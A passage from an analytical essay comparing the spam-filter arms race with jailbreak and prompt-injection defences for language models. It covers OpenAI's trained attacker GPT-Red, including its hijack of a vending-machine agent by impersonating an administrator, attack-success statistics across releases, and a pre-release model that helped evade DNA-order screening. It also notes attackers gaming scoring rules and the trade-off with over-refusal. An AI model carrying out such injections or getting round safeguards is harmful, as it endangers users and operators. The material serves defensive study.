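The account comes from the company that built the system, and it gives no figures for how the length of the phases changed over the years. It does show attackers moving to more expensive methods, which is closer to escalation than to a return to old methods.

### What automatic rewriting changes

A language model can write a different version of a message for every recipient, which makes the mutate phase shorter and cheaper. In the invented example, suppose the operator has cut the first two phases to three hours in total, so the attacker makes no profit. If rewriting now takes one hour instead of 24 and costs $30 instead of $300, the last two phases total 13 hours and the profit rises to $16.88 an hour, almost what it was at the start. This applies only if new wording is enough to get past the filter, which it isn't when the filter blocks the sender's address.

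Spammers could already vary their wording automatically before language models, but few seem to have done so. In American Scientist's *How Many Ways Can You Spell V1@gra?* (2007), Brian Hayes estimated at least a million readable ways to disguise "Viagra" and noted that a simple program could generate them. He read about 10,000 of his own spam messages, found 113 spellings, and searched for them in the 88,324 messages he had received over three years. Only a few of the spellings looked as if such a program had produced them. For example, three similar spellings appeared once each within a few days in June 2006, and no similar ones appeared later.

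Spammers more often used a disguised spelling repeatedly for a few months and then stopped using it for a while. Ordinary spellings were by far the most common, although Hayes's filter caught nearly all the messages whatever spelling they used. Many spammers were therefore not making even the easiest changes. One reason may be that they didn't need to. Hayes suggests that some customers looked for offers in their spam folders, in which case a good filter helped the spammers too.

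### The share of email that was spam

Spammers sent much more email while filters improved. *A Study on Evolution of Email Spam Over Fifteen Years* (Wang, Irani and Pu, 2013), citing a 2011 industry report, states that spam rose from about 10% of all email in 1998 to as much as 90%. The security company Kaspersky later reported that spam's share of email fell steadily through 2012 to its lowest level in five years.

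Spam grew more relative to legitimate mail than these percentages suggest. It went from one message for every nine legitimate ones, at 10%, to nine for every legitimate one, at 90%, which is an 81-fold increase. At the later ratio, a filter would have to block 98.8% of spam to give a user the same proportion of spam as an unfiltered inbox in 1998.

Better filters may have increased the volume of spam. If a filter blocks 90% of a spammer's messages, the spammer has to send ten times as many to reach the same number of people. Whether that is worthwhile depends on how much the extra messages cost to send.

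### How spammers made money

Researchers infiltrated the Storm botnet and observed how much its spam could earn. *The Economics of Spam*, a post on the security writer Bruce Schneier's website, quotes their results. In 26 days, almost 350 million messages led to 28 sales, or one for every 12.5 million messages. The sales would have brought in $2,731.88, or about $105 a day. The researchers estimated that they had seen only about 1.5% of the botnet, so the whole campaign may have taken in about $7,000 a day.

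Spammers get only part of this money. MIT's course notes *The economics of spam* divide the business into three steps: advertising the product, providing a website for people who click, and taking payment and delivering the goods. Spammers typically handle the advertising for a commission of 30% to 50%, while an affiliate programme runs most of the rest, including dealings with banks. The notes give the retail price of sending a million spam messages as $60.

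Together, these figures give only a rough idea of the margins, because they describe different sellers and possibly different years. At the retail price, sending 350 million messages would cost $21,000. A spammer's commission on the Storm sales would have been between $820 and $1,366, so breaking even would have required a price of $2.34 to $3.90 per million messages. According to the MIT notes, people who run their own botnets pay much less than the retail price, and the Storm campaign would have made sense only for them.

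Such a business depends on several quantities at once. A spammer makes a profit when:

$$d \times s \times p \times k > c$$

Here *d* is the share of messages that reach a reader, *s* the number of completed sales per delivered message, *p* the price of the product, *k* the commission and *c* the cost of sending one message. A better text filter lowers *d*. A reputation system, which scores a sender's address or domain by its past behaviour, also lowers *d*, and it raises *c* because the spammer has to keep finding new addresses. Taking down a botnet raises *c* by removing cheap senders. For example, if the Storm spammer had to pay the retail price for sending, the campaign would lose about $20,000.

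Blocking payments takes effect after the spammer has paid to send the messages and attracted a customer. If no bank processes the payment, *s* falls to zero for that sale. Rewording the messages doesn't help, so the affiliate programme has to find another bank, which is probably much harder than finding another spelling. Payment is therefore a possible bottleneck for many spammers who use the same programme.

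### Did better classifiers or higher costs contain spam?

There is good evidence that classifiers kept much of the spam out of inboxes. Hayes's filter caught almost every Viagra advertisement in his collection, and the 2009 release of SpamAssassin caught most of the spam in Guerra and colleagues' archive. Many spamming techniques also became rare after filters began to detect them.

But classifiers didn't make spammers stop. Filters that learn from examples became popular after 2002, when the programmer Paul Graham published his essay *A Plan for Spam*, yet spam still made up as much as 90% of email around 2011. If better text classification had been enough to make spam unprofitable, the volume should have fallen much earlier.

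Rising costs could explain the later decline. The Storm figures suggest that some campaigns had such thin margins that a modest increase in the price of sending would have ended them. At Facebook, phishers got round filters based on wording by adding punctuation and images, but checks on addresses forced them to acquire botnets. However, these studies didn't measure spammers' costs over time, and filters were also improving during the period Kaspersky's figures cover, so the evidence shows only that higher costs could have reduced spam.

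The two explanations are also hard to separate, because a better filter raises the cost of each sale. If it halves the share of messages that get through, the spammer must pay for twice as many messages per customer. That matters little when a thousand messages cost a hundredth of a cent, but a great deal at the retail price. Most plausibly, classifiers protected users while cheap sending kept spam profitable, and they reduced the volume of spam only where sending had also become expensive. A sudden botnet takedown would be a better test, since it changes the cost of sending overnight while the filters stay the same.

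Containing spam was also expensive. Rao and Reiley (2012) estimated in *The Economics of Spam* that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, about 100 times the roughly $200 million that spammers and the merchants they advertised took in worldwide. They add that the losses would have been much higher if companies hadn't invested in anti-spam technology.

### What settled and what kept changing

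Up-to-date filters seem to have stayed fairly stable in their effectiveness. *The evolution of spam and SpamAssassin*, an undergraduate project at Worcester Polytechnic Institute, followed spam and the filter for two years and found that SpamAssassin's effectiveness hadn't changed substantially. Here the success rate settled while tactics kept changing, although two years is a short time and the stability lasted only because developers kept updating the filter.

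Much of spam's basic form was stable too. Guerra and colleagues describe a 2004 study by Sullivan, who applied SpamAssassin's rules to 2,500 spam messages and reduced the results to two combined measures. One stayed constant over time and accounted for 70% of the information in the data, while the other changed and accounted for 16%. Sullivan concluded that spam evolves slowly. This fits Hayes's observation that most spammers kept the ordinary spelling.

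Topics and formats changed much more. In the 5.1 million messages that Wang and colleagues studied, business news was the most common topic until 2004. Software then led for about a year before business news returned, followed by several other topics. By 2013 the leading topic was account information, often in messages that imitated social media companies. The share of spam containing web pages peaked in 2003, 2007 and 2009, with low points in between.

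These returns resemble a cycle, but Wang and colleagues can't show that an old tactic had started to work again, because they didn't run filters on the messages. Their archive also comes from one collector's trap addresses, so changes in those addresses can affect the results. In 2006, for example, a single trap that accepted mail for any name produced a large spike, mostly of duplicates.

The route spam took to its recipients changed mainly in one direction, from an average of two computers per message in 1998 to almost eight in 2013. Wang and colleagues suggest that spammers added intermediate computers to make themselves harder to trace. Some of the increase may instead reflect changes in how recipients' mail systems handled messages, but the overall trend fits the move from direct sending to proxies and botnets that other researchers had observed.

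## Self-play training and outside tests of frontier models

Spam filters have faced real opponents for decades, but language models sold to the public have faced them for only a few years. Developers train some of the strongest attackers themselves. OpenAI described the largest of these, GPT-Red, in July 2026. It began as a copy of GPT-5.5, then the company's best model. Wallace and colleagues trained it with roughly as much computation as OpenAI spends on the reinforcement learning of a recent GPT-5 model, and they know of no larger safety training run. OpenAI then used GPT-Red's attacks to train GPT-5.6, which it released to the public.

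### How GPT-Red trains

GPT-Red trains mostly on indirect and direct prompt injection. In an indirect injection, the attacker plants instructions in an email or a web page. In a direct injection, the attacker writes to the model as its user and tries to override instructions from the business that set it up.

Wallace and colleagues built most of the exercises from tasks that OpenAI already used to teach its models ordinary skills. For example, when the defender is summarising a user's inbox, the training program pauses it as it opens an email, lets GPT-Red edit the body, and then lets the defender continue. The same method produced exercises in web browsing, calendars, programming and other software. In some exercises, GPT-Red has to put the whole attack into an image, such as a scanned receipt.

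GPT-Red can change only one tool result or a few unimportant files, and it can't touch files that hold the user's standing instructions. It usually sees the user's latest message and the text it will replace. It can try a limited number of drafts on the defender, and it often receives the probabilities that the defender gave to each word of its reply. These probabilities can show that a failed draft came close to working.

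Wallace and colleagues found that an untrained attacker did better by revising drafts in sequence than by sending the same number of unrelated ones, and the advantage grew with the number of tries. GPT-Red also learned to write small programs that test many drafts at once. In one harmless exercise, the defender had to report the first car brand in a message, and GPT-Red had to make the defender report a later one. GPT-Red tested five drafts five times each. Four worked every time and the fifth worked once, so it submitted one of the reliable four.

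### Checks on the attacks

An attacker that learns from rewards will learn to cheat if cheating is rewarded. Wallace and colleagues therefore use ordinary programs and language models to reject attacks that break the rules, for example by exceeding a length limit or by returning data in a format that the real tool would never produce. Jailbreaks go through two further checks. One rejects prompts in which the attacker supplies the dangerous material and requests only a translation or some other superficial change, since the attacker would learn nothing new from the answer. The other rejects prompts that don't look like a plausible conversation.

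Some of the attacks that pass still exploit the scoring rather than the defender. In one exercise, the defender had instructions never to use unusual symbols. The attacker asked for a reply in Chinese, and the scoring program counted the Chinese characters as a violation. Wallace and colleagues say their attackers often use ambiguities like this, so part of the measured success rate reflects unclear instructions.

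The rewards also determine what kind of game the two sides are playing. Direct injection is often zero-sum, with one side gaining what the other loses. In indirect injection, the defender must ignore the planted instructions and also complete the user's original task, so it can't earn the full reward by abandoning any task that looks suspicious. This discourages the equivalent of over-refusal. The requirement to complete the task also means that the two rewards no longer cancel out, so Robinson's theorem doesn't apply.

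### Dips and recoveries during training

To study how the contest develops, Wallace and colleagues ran smaller experiments on direct injection, with a smaller GPT-5 model as the defender. The attacker's success rate repeatedly fell when the defender learned to stop a tactic, then recovered when the attacker found another.

That pattern alone would also fit a cycle like the one in the two-tactic game. But when Wallace and colleagues tested saved attackers against earlier and later defenders, later attackers did better against nearly every version of the defender, and early attackers did poorly. The more complex tactics, such as imitating the defender's reasoning, appeared only later in training.

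The defender also improved, and its resistance to attacks outside its training rose almost steadily. Wallace and colleagues trained other defenders against attackers that didn't learn. Those defenders improved more slowly and finished weaker, even when the attackers could revise their drafts. Both sides made lasting gains in the main experiment, so it looks like escalation, though only for the length of the run. It also differs from the outward spiral that simultaneous updates produce in the two-tactic game, possibly because the defender could learn something useful against several tactics at once, as with the double guard.

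When the researchers trained only the attacker, it got better against the defender it was facing but worse against others, and it was more likely to settle on a few tactics. Liu and colleagues saw the same thing in a much smaller model. In early experiments with a single defender that also learned, the attacker still often settled on a few tactics.

The researchers addressed this by training the attacker against a population of defenders with different weaknesses, which kept it from relying on a single tactic. In theory, a population of old attackers similarly helps a defender by keeping it from dropping protections it will need again. In one test, an attacker trained against nine frozen models. Many of the attacks it found for one model failed when the researchers replayed them against the other eight, so the attacker had learned to look for weaknesses specific to each model. For the full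 training run, the defenders included OpenAI's most robust earlier models, up to GPT-5.5.

### How strong an attacker it became

A low success rate against one's own defender can be a sign of a weak attacker, as MAGIC's results showed. GPT-Red did well against defenders and in settings that were new to it. Wallace and colleagues used scenarios from a public competition in late 2025 in which people tried to hijack AI agents with indirect injections (Dziemian and colleagues, 2026). They removed the human attacks and had models write new ones against GPT-5.1. GPT-5.5 did about as well as the human competitors when it had a single try and could not test its attack first. It did better when it could test drafts on the defender, and GPT-Red did better still. Wallace and colleagues add that people may find kinds of attack that GPT-Red never produces.

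In another test, GPT-Red and GPT-5.5 each tried to make a programming agent leak data in ten scenarios. Both made similar progress on the easy scenarios, but GPT-5.5 then stalled while GPT-Red kept finding attacks for the hard ones.

GPT-Red also attacked an AI agent that runs a vending machine in OpenAI's office. GPT-Red had a description of the agent and a simulation to practise in. Its three goals were to cut the price of an expensive item to 50 cents, to make the agent order a new item worth over $100 and offer it for 50 cents, and to cancel another customer's order. It achieved all three by making its message appear to come from a trusted administrator.

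### What GPT-5.6 learned

OpenAI had trained each new model since GPT-5.2 on attacks from earlier versions of GPT-Red, and it trained GPT-5.6 on attacks from GPT-Red itself. To test whether resistance carried over to material left out of training, Wallace and colleagues ranked GPT-Red's attacks by success rate, trained GPT-5.6 on the weaker half and tested it on the stronger half. They also held back one set of tasks from each area, and the whole area of agentic programming.

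| Test of GPT-5.6 | Attacks resisted |
|---|---|
| GPT-Red's strongest attacks, and tasks held back from training | More than 50%, up to 89% |
| Saved attacks that imitate the model's own reasoning | 95.9% |
| New attacks by GPT-Red in the competition's scenarios | More than 96% |
| Saved human attacks from the competition | 100% |

The first row is the best evidence that GPT-5.6 learned something general, because those attacks were new to the model. That row also has the most failures. Some of them come from errors in the tests, which Wallace and colleagues say can keep any model from a perfect score.

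The second row shows the largest improvement, since GPT-5.1 had resisted only 5.2% of the same attacks. But the attacker specialised in one tactic, which GPT-5.6's training covered. GPT-5.1 is also several versions older and had no training on attacks from a learned attacker. A comparison with the previous model gives a better idea of the pace of improvement. OpenAI announced that GPT-5.6 Sol, the main version of the model, had a sixth as many failures on its hardest direct-injection test. The Hacker News (2026) reports that the comparison was with GPT-5.5, which came out four months earlier.

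For the third row, GPT-Red could try its drafts on GPT-5.6 before submitting them, and the model had none of the outside safeguards that a real attacker would meet. GPT-Red's success rate fell with every model from GPT-5.3 on, and ended below 4%. However, GPT-Red had trained only against models up to GPT-5.5, so the defender had been updated last, as in the lifelong-alignment experiment. An attacker trained against GPT-5.6 might have done considerably better.

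The perfect score in the last row is the least informative about future attacks. People wrote the attacks in that test for older models and had no chance to adapt them to GPT-5.6. In 2025, Nasr and colleagues found that published defences did far worse against attacks tuned to them.

How an attack reaches the model also matters. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 rarely failed when an attack came directly through the chat, but failed more often when it came through tools and outside content. Unlike a user's message, which always arrives in the same place, an attack in outside content could be in any of the thousands of documents an agent may read.

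Wallace and colleagues also replayed attacks from GPT-Red's training against older models that had not been among its opponents. These attacks worked up to nearly twice as often on the earliest GPT-5 models. This again fits lasting improvement better than a cycle, in which some older model should have stopped the latest attacks unusually well.

### Refusals had less training

Much less is known about how GPT-Red performs on jailbreaks than on prompt injection. Wallace and colleagues say it has had less training on jailbreaks and on attacks that take several messages than on text-based prompt injection. All the GPT-5.6 results above concern prompt injection, so they are little evidence of how well the model recognises a dangerous request.

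OpenAI relied heavily on searching for attacks and then closing the gaps to build GPT-5.6's jailbreak defences. It used more than 700,000 A100 chip-hours to search automatically for universal jailbreaks, which are single methods that work on many different harmful requests. When someone reports a jailbreak, OpenAI reproduces it, introduces a fix and tests again. Much of this work went into the whole system, including its classifiers, rather than into the model's own refusals.

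The model's own refusals improved more with GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026. OpenAI reports that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests with cybersecurity jailbreaks, compared with 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-5.6 therefore failed on 41% of these jailbreaks, although fewer than 4% of GPT-Red's indirect injections had worked on it.

Half of the saved jailbreaks used to test GPT-6 Astra came from an attacker that OpenAI had kept out of the model's training. This helps show whether the model has only learned the habits of its training opponent. OpenAI also tested it against attackers that hold a conversation and adjust to each reply. These were quite different from the training attackers, and GPT-6 Astra did better against them than earlier models had. The improvement is encouraging because defenders in the small co-training experiments remained weakest against attacks of this kind.

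OpenAI also reports that GPT-6 Astra refuses fewer harmless requests than GPT-5.6 and adds fewer unnecessary warnings. If so, the higher refusal rates on jailbreaks didn't come from refusing more of everything. But when OpenAI's systems flag a user as a possible high risk, the model refuses a wider range of requests, including some with legitimate uses. Any harmless users who are flagged may therefore have more legitimate requests refused, and this largely wouldn't show up in an average over all users.

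### The number of tries

In GPT-6 Astra's prompt injection results, resistance to indirect injections rose from 96.23% to 99.79%, and resistance to direct injections reached 99.99%. These are averages per attempt. If every attempt had the same independent chance of success, an attacker making 100 indirect injection attempts would succeed at least once 98% of the time at the old rate and 19% of the time at the new one. That is a large improvement, but a 0.21% failure rate per attempt sounds much safer than a 19% chance of at least one success in 100 attempts.

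Real attempts are not independent, as figures for an older Anthropic model show. Superalign, a blog that reproduces Anthropic's test results for Claude Opus 4.6, gives these success rates for prompt injections:

| What the agent was doing | Outside safeguards | Tries allowed | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 1 | 17.8% |
| Operating a computer through its screen | Off | 200 | 78.6% |
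| Operating a computer through its screen | On | 200 | 57.1% |
| Programming with a limited set of tools | Off | 200 | 0% |
| Programming with a limited set of tools | On | 200 | 0% |

If each try had worked 17.8% of the time in every scenario, eight tries would have reached 79%. The attacker needed up to 200, so the chance of success must have varied greatly between scenarios. The attacker succeeded quickly in some, but failed in about a fifth even after 200 tries. This is better for defenders than the simple calculation suggests, because repeated tries don't always succeed. It also means that nobody can work out the rate for 200 tries from the rate for one, so developers have to measure it.

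The last two rows come from the same model as the others. The success rate depended more on the agent's task than on whether the safeguards were on. Switching them on lowered the rate for computer use by about 21 points.

OpenAI's cheaper models are less resistant than its best one. *OpenAI：GPT-6在面对越狱攻击时表现出更强的抵御能力*, a Chinese news report by 鲍 (Bao) on the October 2026 release of GPT-6 in ChatGPT, gives resistance rates against indirect injections of 97.13% for GPT-6 Sol, the version for paying users, and 95.80% for GPT-6 Luna, the free version. GPT-6 Luna's rate is slightly below the 96.23% that OpenAI gives as the starting point for GPT-6 Astra's improvement. If the tests match, free users in October had slightly less protection than the previous generation's main model provided. GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna both resisted jailbreaks spread over a conversation better than GPT-5.6 Sol did, however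 many tries the attacker had.

### Releases that lost ground

Resistance to jailbreaks hasn't risen with every release. GPT-5.2 came in two versions, one that reasons before it answers and one that answers at once. In OpenAI's jailbreak tests for the release, the reasoning version did better than its predecessor, but the instant version did worse than its own. Some of the instant version's apparent failures were grading mistakes. The rest seemed to be a real loss of resistance to some requests for help with illegal activities. It still did better than the instant version from two releases before.

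A larger loss appeared in an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra. SecureBio, which tests AI models for biological risks, received access on 26 October 2026, three weeks before release. One of its tests asks an agent to get around the screening that DNA suppliers use to catch dangerous orders. With OpenAI's biological classifiers switched off, earlier models had refused every such request before their release. The early version of GPT-6.2 Astra refused 2.1% of them, according to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026). Sometimes it replaced the dangerous sequence with a harmless one and kept helping, but the user could have applied the same help to the dangerous sequence.

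SecureBio reported the problem on 30 October, and OpenAI supplied updated versions of the model on 6 November. With the classifiers off, the new version refused every request in the test. The versions with full safeguards had blocked them all from the start, so a member of the public would not have got this help just by asking. But SecureBio points out that an attacker may get past the classifiers with a jailbreak, and that OpenAI can switch them off for trusted customers. In both cases, the model's own refusals are the remaining protection.

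SecureBio's test used plain requests with no jailbreak attempt, so the early version lacked a refusal that its predecessors had, rather than facing a cleverer attacker. The episode resembles the forgetting in the co-training experiments, but the cause may be different. A new commercial model may go through much of its safety training from scratch, and that training can miss something the last model's training covered. Either way, something that had stopped working for attackers may work again. A developer with a saved test can notice such a gap before release, as happened here. This one lasted at most a few weeks and never reached the public.

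OpenAI found a related problem itself. Its *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) reports losses in jailbreak resistance, to which the company responded by changing where both GPT-6.2 models draw the line on high-risk requests. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz (2026) credits OpenAI for reporting this plainly and judges that the change only partly made up for the losses. Like the wider safety margin that Anthropic set for Claude Fable 5, a stricter line may also block legitimate work, such as ordinary security research.

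OpenAI had checked that jailbreaks from earlier testing periods no longer worked on GPT-6 Astra. The spam researchers tested for forgetting in the same way, by running old messages through new filters. The losses in Astra's next public version suggest that this test needs to be repeated for every release.

### People as attackers

Learned attackers can run continuously, but they tend to try the kinds of attack their training favoured, so developers also invite people to attack their systems. Zou and colleagues described one large public competition against AI agents in 2025, and the competition from late 2025 supplied the scenarios for GPT-Red. Such competitions bring in many people with different ideas. Developers can save the attacks and replay them against later models, but saved attacks can't adapt as the competitors could.

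Failure First's *AI Safety Research Digest* (2026) describes a bounty that OpenAI announced in April 2026 for GPT-5.5. OpenAI offered $25,000 to the first person to find a single prompt that would get the model to answer all five of the company's biological safety questions. The prompt had to work from the start of a new conversation and without triggering moderation. Applicants needed experience in security, biosecurity or testing AI systems. Testing ran from 28 April to 27 July and covered only GPT-5.5 in Codex Desktop, OpenAI's programming application, not the ChatGPT website.

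These terms set a higher bar than most laboratory tests. A prompt that works on four questions out of five would have an 80% success rate in a laboratory, but it doesn't win the main prize. The attacker also has to get past the whole system, whereas OpenAI's published jailbreak tests switch off the outside safeguards. An unclaimed prize therefore wouldn't rule out many successful attacks on single questions. Whether anyone claims the prize also depends on its size, because someone who could sell a jailbreak for more elsewhere has little reason to hand it over for $25,000.

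### Why the results don't form one trend line

Plotting all these percentages on one graph would not reliably show whether attack success is levelling off, because results vary widely between tests even for a single model. The attack success rate against GPT-5.6 was 0% for saved human injections, under 4% for new ones by GPT-Red and 41% for cybersecurity jailbreaks. The graph could show improvement, decline or no change depending on the order of the tests.

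Developers also choose many test attacks because they beat earlier models. OpenAI's saved jailbreaks came from attackers told to break earlier GPT models, and the company warns that older models naturally do badly on them. Suppose two models each resist 90% of all known attacks, and their failures are independent. If a developer tests both on 100 attacks that beat the older model, the older model resists none and the newer one resists about 90, although the two are equally good. Using a held-out attacker doesn't remove this bias if that attacker was also looking for weaknesses in the older models.

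Tests change as models improve, too. For GPT-5.2, OpenAI removed the jailbreak examples that all its models had consistently handled safely, because nearly all models were getting full marks. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, it had retired two of its prompt injection tests for the same reason. Suppose a model handles 960 of 1,000 prompts safely, including 900 that every model handles safely. If those 900 are removed, its score falls from 96% to 60%, although the model hasn't changed. A graph that joined the old and new scores would wrongly suggest a sudden loss of safety.

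OpenAI therefore warns against comparing scores from different system cards, the safety reports that accompany its models. It revises its policies, graders and test data between releases. The older models in a comparison may also have changed, because OpenAI often tests their latest versions rather than the original releases.

Comparisons within one test are much more reliable. The best of those above is GPT-Red's attack on each model from GPT-5.3 to GPT-5.6, which used the same attacker and scenarios for every model. It amounts to one row of a cross-play matrix, and the attack success rate falls from the older models to the newer ones. To complete the matrix, OpenAI would have to run earlier versions of GPT-Red against the newest models, and also train new attackers against those models until the attackers stopped improving. The earlier versions would show whether defeated tactics had begun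 to work again, and the new attackers would show how much of the fall occurred because GPT-Red had not yet been trained against the newer models.

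## What the record of filters predicts for model refusals

The history of spam and malware can help predict what will happen with jailbreaks, but only where the same forces apply. Some of the forces that contained spam are weaker for jailbreaks, and a few are stronger.

### What an attack has to preserve

A spam message has to include a way to buy something, and malware has to run, so both contain features the attacker can't remove, such as the script in a malicious PDF. A jailbreak prompt can be a story, a puzzle or a page of code, as long as the model's reply is useful to the attacker. Attackers can therefore disguise prompts from prompt filters in an almost endless number of ways. This favours escalation over cycling, because the attacker seldom needs to reuse an old disguise.

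The reply leaves an attacker less room for disguise, because it must contain the dangerous information in a form the attacker can use. The contest is therefore more likely to settle when filters read replies. An AI agent's actions can be easier still to control. *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard* (Amer, Kinczel and Long, 2026) proves that a monitor can stop every forbidden action and allow every permitted one if someone can list the forbidden actions and the monitor can see and stop each one before it happens. A ban on deleting certain files can meet these conditions, unlike a ban on harmful advice.

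### Feedback and the value of one success

A jailbreak attacker can see from the model's reply within seconds whether an attempt worked, whereas spammers need test accounts to find out whether a filter caught their message. Facebook hid its responses from phishers, but a developer can't easily hide a refusal from the person who made the request. Quick, easy feedback favours escalation because a learning attacker improves with each result.

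Spam also had to work in bulk to make money, whereas one dangerous answer may be all that a jailbreak attacker wants. A success rate low enough to ruin a spammer could still be too high for a model. Amer and colleagues give a lower limit for the expected loss per use of a system:

$$\text{expected loss}\;\ge\;\alpha\,\sigma\,\lambda$$

Here *α* is the share of uses that are attacks, *σ* the chance that an attack gets a forbidden answer past the filter, and *λ* the minimum damage such an answer does. Suppose one use in a million is an attack, 1% of attacks succeed, and each success does at least $100 million of damage. The expected loss is at least $1 per use, however accurate the filter is on ordinary traffic. Such attackers may keep trying at success rates that would make a spammer give up, so the economic pressure towards settling is weaker.

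The pressure is stronger when a harmful project needs many answers. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical developer who measures how long testers take to get answers to a set of harmful requests, then estimates how many would-be attackers would spend that long. If jailbreaking takes more time than the answers save, most attackers gain nothing from the model, and the contest can settle as it did for unprofitable spam.

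### The price of blocking harmless requests

Filter makers let some spam through because blocking real mail was worse. Anthropic faced a similar choice with Claude Fable 5. At launch, it reported that the model's safeguards triggered in less than 5% of sessions on average, but *Anthropic loosens Claude Fable 5's biology safeguards* (Constantin, 2026) reports that they blocked almost all biology questions. Anthropic then announced changes that cut biology blocks by about 85% (*Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards*, 2026). In cybersecurity, the company had moved the other way, and its *Redeploying Fable 5* acknowledges that a new classifier flagged more harmless requests during routine coding.

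This trade-off favours an attack success rate that settles above zero, at the point where the developer would rather miss some attacks than block more ordinary users. That point depends partly on how much a false positive annoys users. When a Fable 5 safeguard triggers, a less capable model answers instead, which is less annoying than a refusal. A developer who uses this method can probably tolerate more false positives and so achieve a lower attack success rate.

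### Fast filters, slow models and public copies

Facebook could respond to an attack within hours, and Piet and colleagues retrained their jailbreak detector every week. An early test, *Rapid Response* (2024), reports that retraining a filter on a few examples of new jailbreaks, expanded with artificial variants, substantially reduced the success of both similar and unfamiliar jailbreaks. Refusals of harmless requests rose only modestly. Quick updates make settling more likely because a new disguise stops working before the attacker gains much from it.

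A model's own refusals lag further behind attacks than filters do, and a new release can lose a protection that the previous one had, as an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra did. Slow, large updates therefore make cycling more likely, unless the developer tests each release against old attacks.

Some developers publish a model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, so that anyone can run the model. An attacker with a copy can try any number of jailbreaks unobserved, or retrain the copy to stop refusing. The developer can publish a safer version but can't recall the old one. SpamAssassin was public too, but spammers had to beat the version on the recipient's mail server, which the recipient could upgrade. With published weights, the attacker chooses the version, so the contest over that model settles in the attacker's favour.

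Attackers can also practise on a public model before attacking a private one, but Wallace and colleagues note that attacks found by automated text search often transfer poorly to other models.

### New abilities and new routes

Email's basic form changed slowly, while language models have gained the ability to process images, browse the web and control other software within a few years. Wallace and colleagues point out that each extension gives attackers more places to attack. A defence trained on text may not work against an instruction in a picture, much as the Android detectors failed when attackers gained new code fragments.

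More capable models also make a successful jailbreak more valuable. Constantin reports that Fable 5 can beat experts on some biology tasks and that, in Anthropic's tests, it could significantly help someone trying to make a biological weapon. New abilities favour escalation because they give attackers new methods and stronger reasons to use them.

### The arithmetic of repeated tries

If each try succeeds with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of at least one success in *N* tries is:

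$$1-(1-p)^N$$

If each jailbreak attempt has a 4% chance of success, an attacker who makes 50 attempts has an 87% chance of succeeding at least once. Lowering the success rate per attempt to 0.1% reduces that chance to about 5%. The rate per attempt falls by a factor of 40, but the attacker's overall chance falls by a factor of about 18. At the lower rate, an attacker who makes 2,000 attempts still has an 86% chance of succeeding at least once.

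Real tries are correlated, as the prompt injection tests of Claude Opus 4.6 showed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) reports that some requests succeeded on nearly every try, while a large share never succeeded in 100 tries. The table compares three invented sets of requests, all with an average success rate of 4% per try. In the middle row, the requests' chances of success follow a beta distribution, a flexible curve for quantities between 0 and 1, with most requests well below the average.

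| How success varies between requests | 1 try | 50 tries | 500 tries |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every request has a 4% chance per try | 4% | 87% | Almost 100% |
| Chances vary widely (beta distribution with parameters 0.4 and 9.6) | 4% | 52% | 80% |
| 4% of requests always succeed and the rest never do | 4% | 4% | 4% |

Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, use the beta distribution to predict the effect of a large number of tries from a small test. If ASR*ₙ* is the success rate after *n* tries, the rate after a larger number *N* is roughly:

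$$\mathrm{ASR}_N\approx 1-(1-\mathrm{ASR}_n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The exponent *α* is the first parameter of the distribution, and a small value means that many requests are very hard to jailbreak. When *α* = 0.4, about 40% of the requests that are unbroken after a given number of tries remain unbroken after ten times as many. Using data from 100 tries per request, the formula predicted success rates at 1,000 tries with an average error of 1.7 percentage points, compared with 12 for a simpler method. Feng and colleagues also compared two attacks and found that the one that did better with one try did worse with 15, so ranking attacks by single tries can mislead.

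Researchers disagree about what happens with very large numbers of tries. *Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) argues that *α* rises slowly with the number of tries, so attacks on hard requests eventually succeed faster than the formula implies. Biroli fitted an alternative formula to attacks that used up to 100 altered versions of each request, with many replies to each version, and the formula extrapolated well to 10,000 versions on small open models. *Depth, Not Breadth* instead models some requests as never succeeding, which would make the success rate level off below 100%. A test of 100 tries can't distinguish these possibilities, since a request with a 0.1% chance per try would fail all 100 about 90% of the time.

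Judging errors accumulate too. If a judge wrongly labels 2% of safe replies as harmful, 50 safe replies will produce at least one false success 64% of the time. *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks* (2026), for example, reports that repeating unchanged requests appeared to succeed 100% of the time when the test only checked for refusal phrases, but 50% of the time with a stricter judge.

All these formulas assume that the attacker learns nothing from failure. A learning attacker does better with the same number of tries, as GPT-Red's training showed. Attackers can also share what they find, so a jailbreak that took one person a thousand tries may work for others on their first.

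### What bans and rate limits change

A rate limit only slows an attacker down. With ten tries a day and a 4% chance of success per try, the attacker still has an 87% chance of succeeding within five days. Stein and colleagues found that attackers on Facebook got round limits on individual accounts by running many fake accounts in parallel.

Bans have more effect when each try has a small chance of success. Suppose the developer bans an account after ten failed tries, and the attacker needs a day to open another. If each try has a 4% chance of success, the attacker has a 34% chance of succeeding before each ban and needs about three accounts on average. If the chance is 0.1%, the attacker needs about 100 accounts, which takes more than three months. The developer may fix the weakness the attacker is looking for in that time.

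Clymer and colleagues describe a hypothetical developer that checks users' identities, bans repeat offenders and updates the model and filters every 24 hours. The developer also pays people to report jailbreaks, and buys jailbreaks on the black market if they become cheap enough for an amateur. To measure the effect of bans, one group of testers times how long it takes to get round the identity checks. The developer then adds that time to the jailbreak testers' total for every ban they would have received. Clymer and colleagues allow one month to respond to a growing risk, but call this figure arbitrary.

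Bans work only if the system detects that failed attempts are attacks. An attacker whose failed attempts look like ordinary questions can keep trying indefinitely. Strict bans will also catch some harmless users.

### Theoretical limits on filtering

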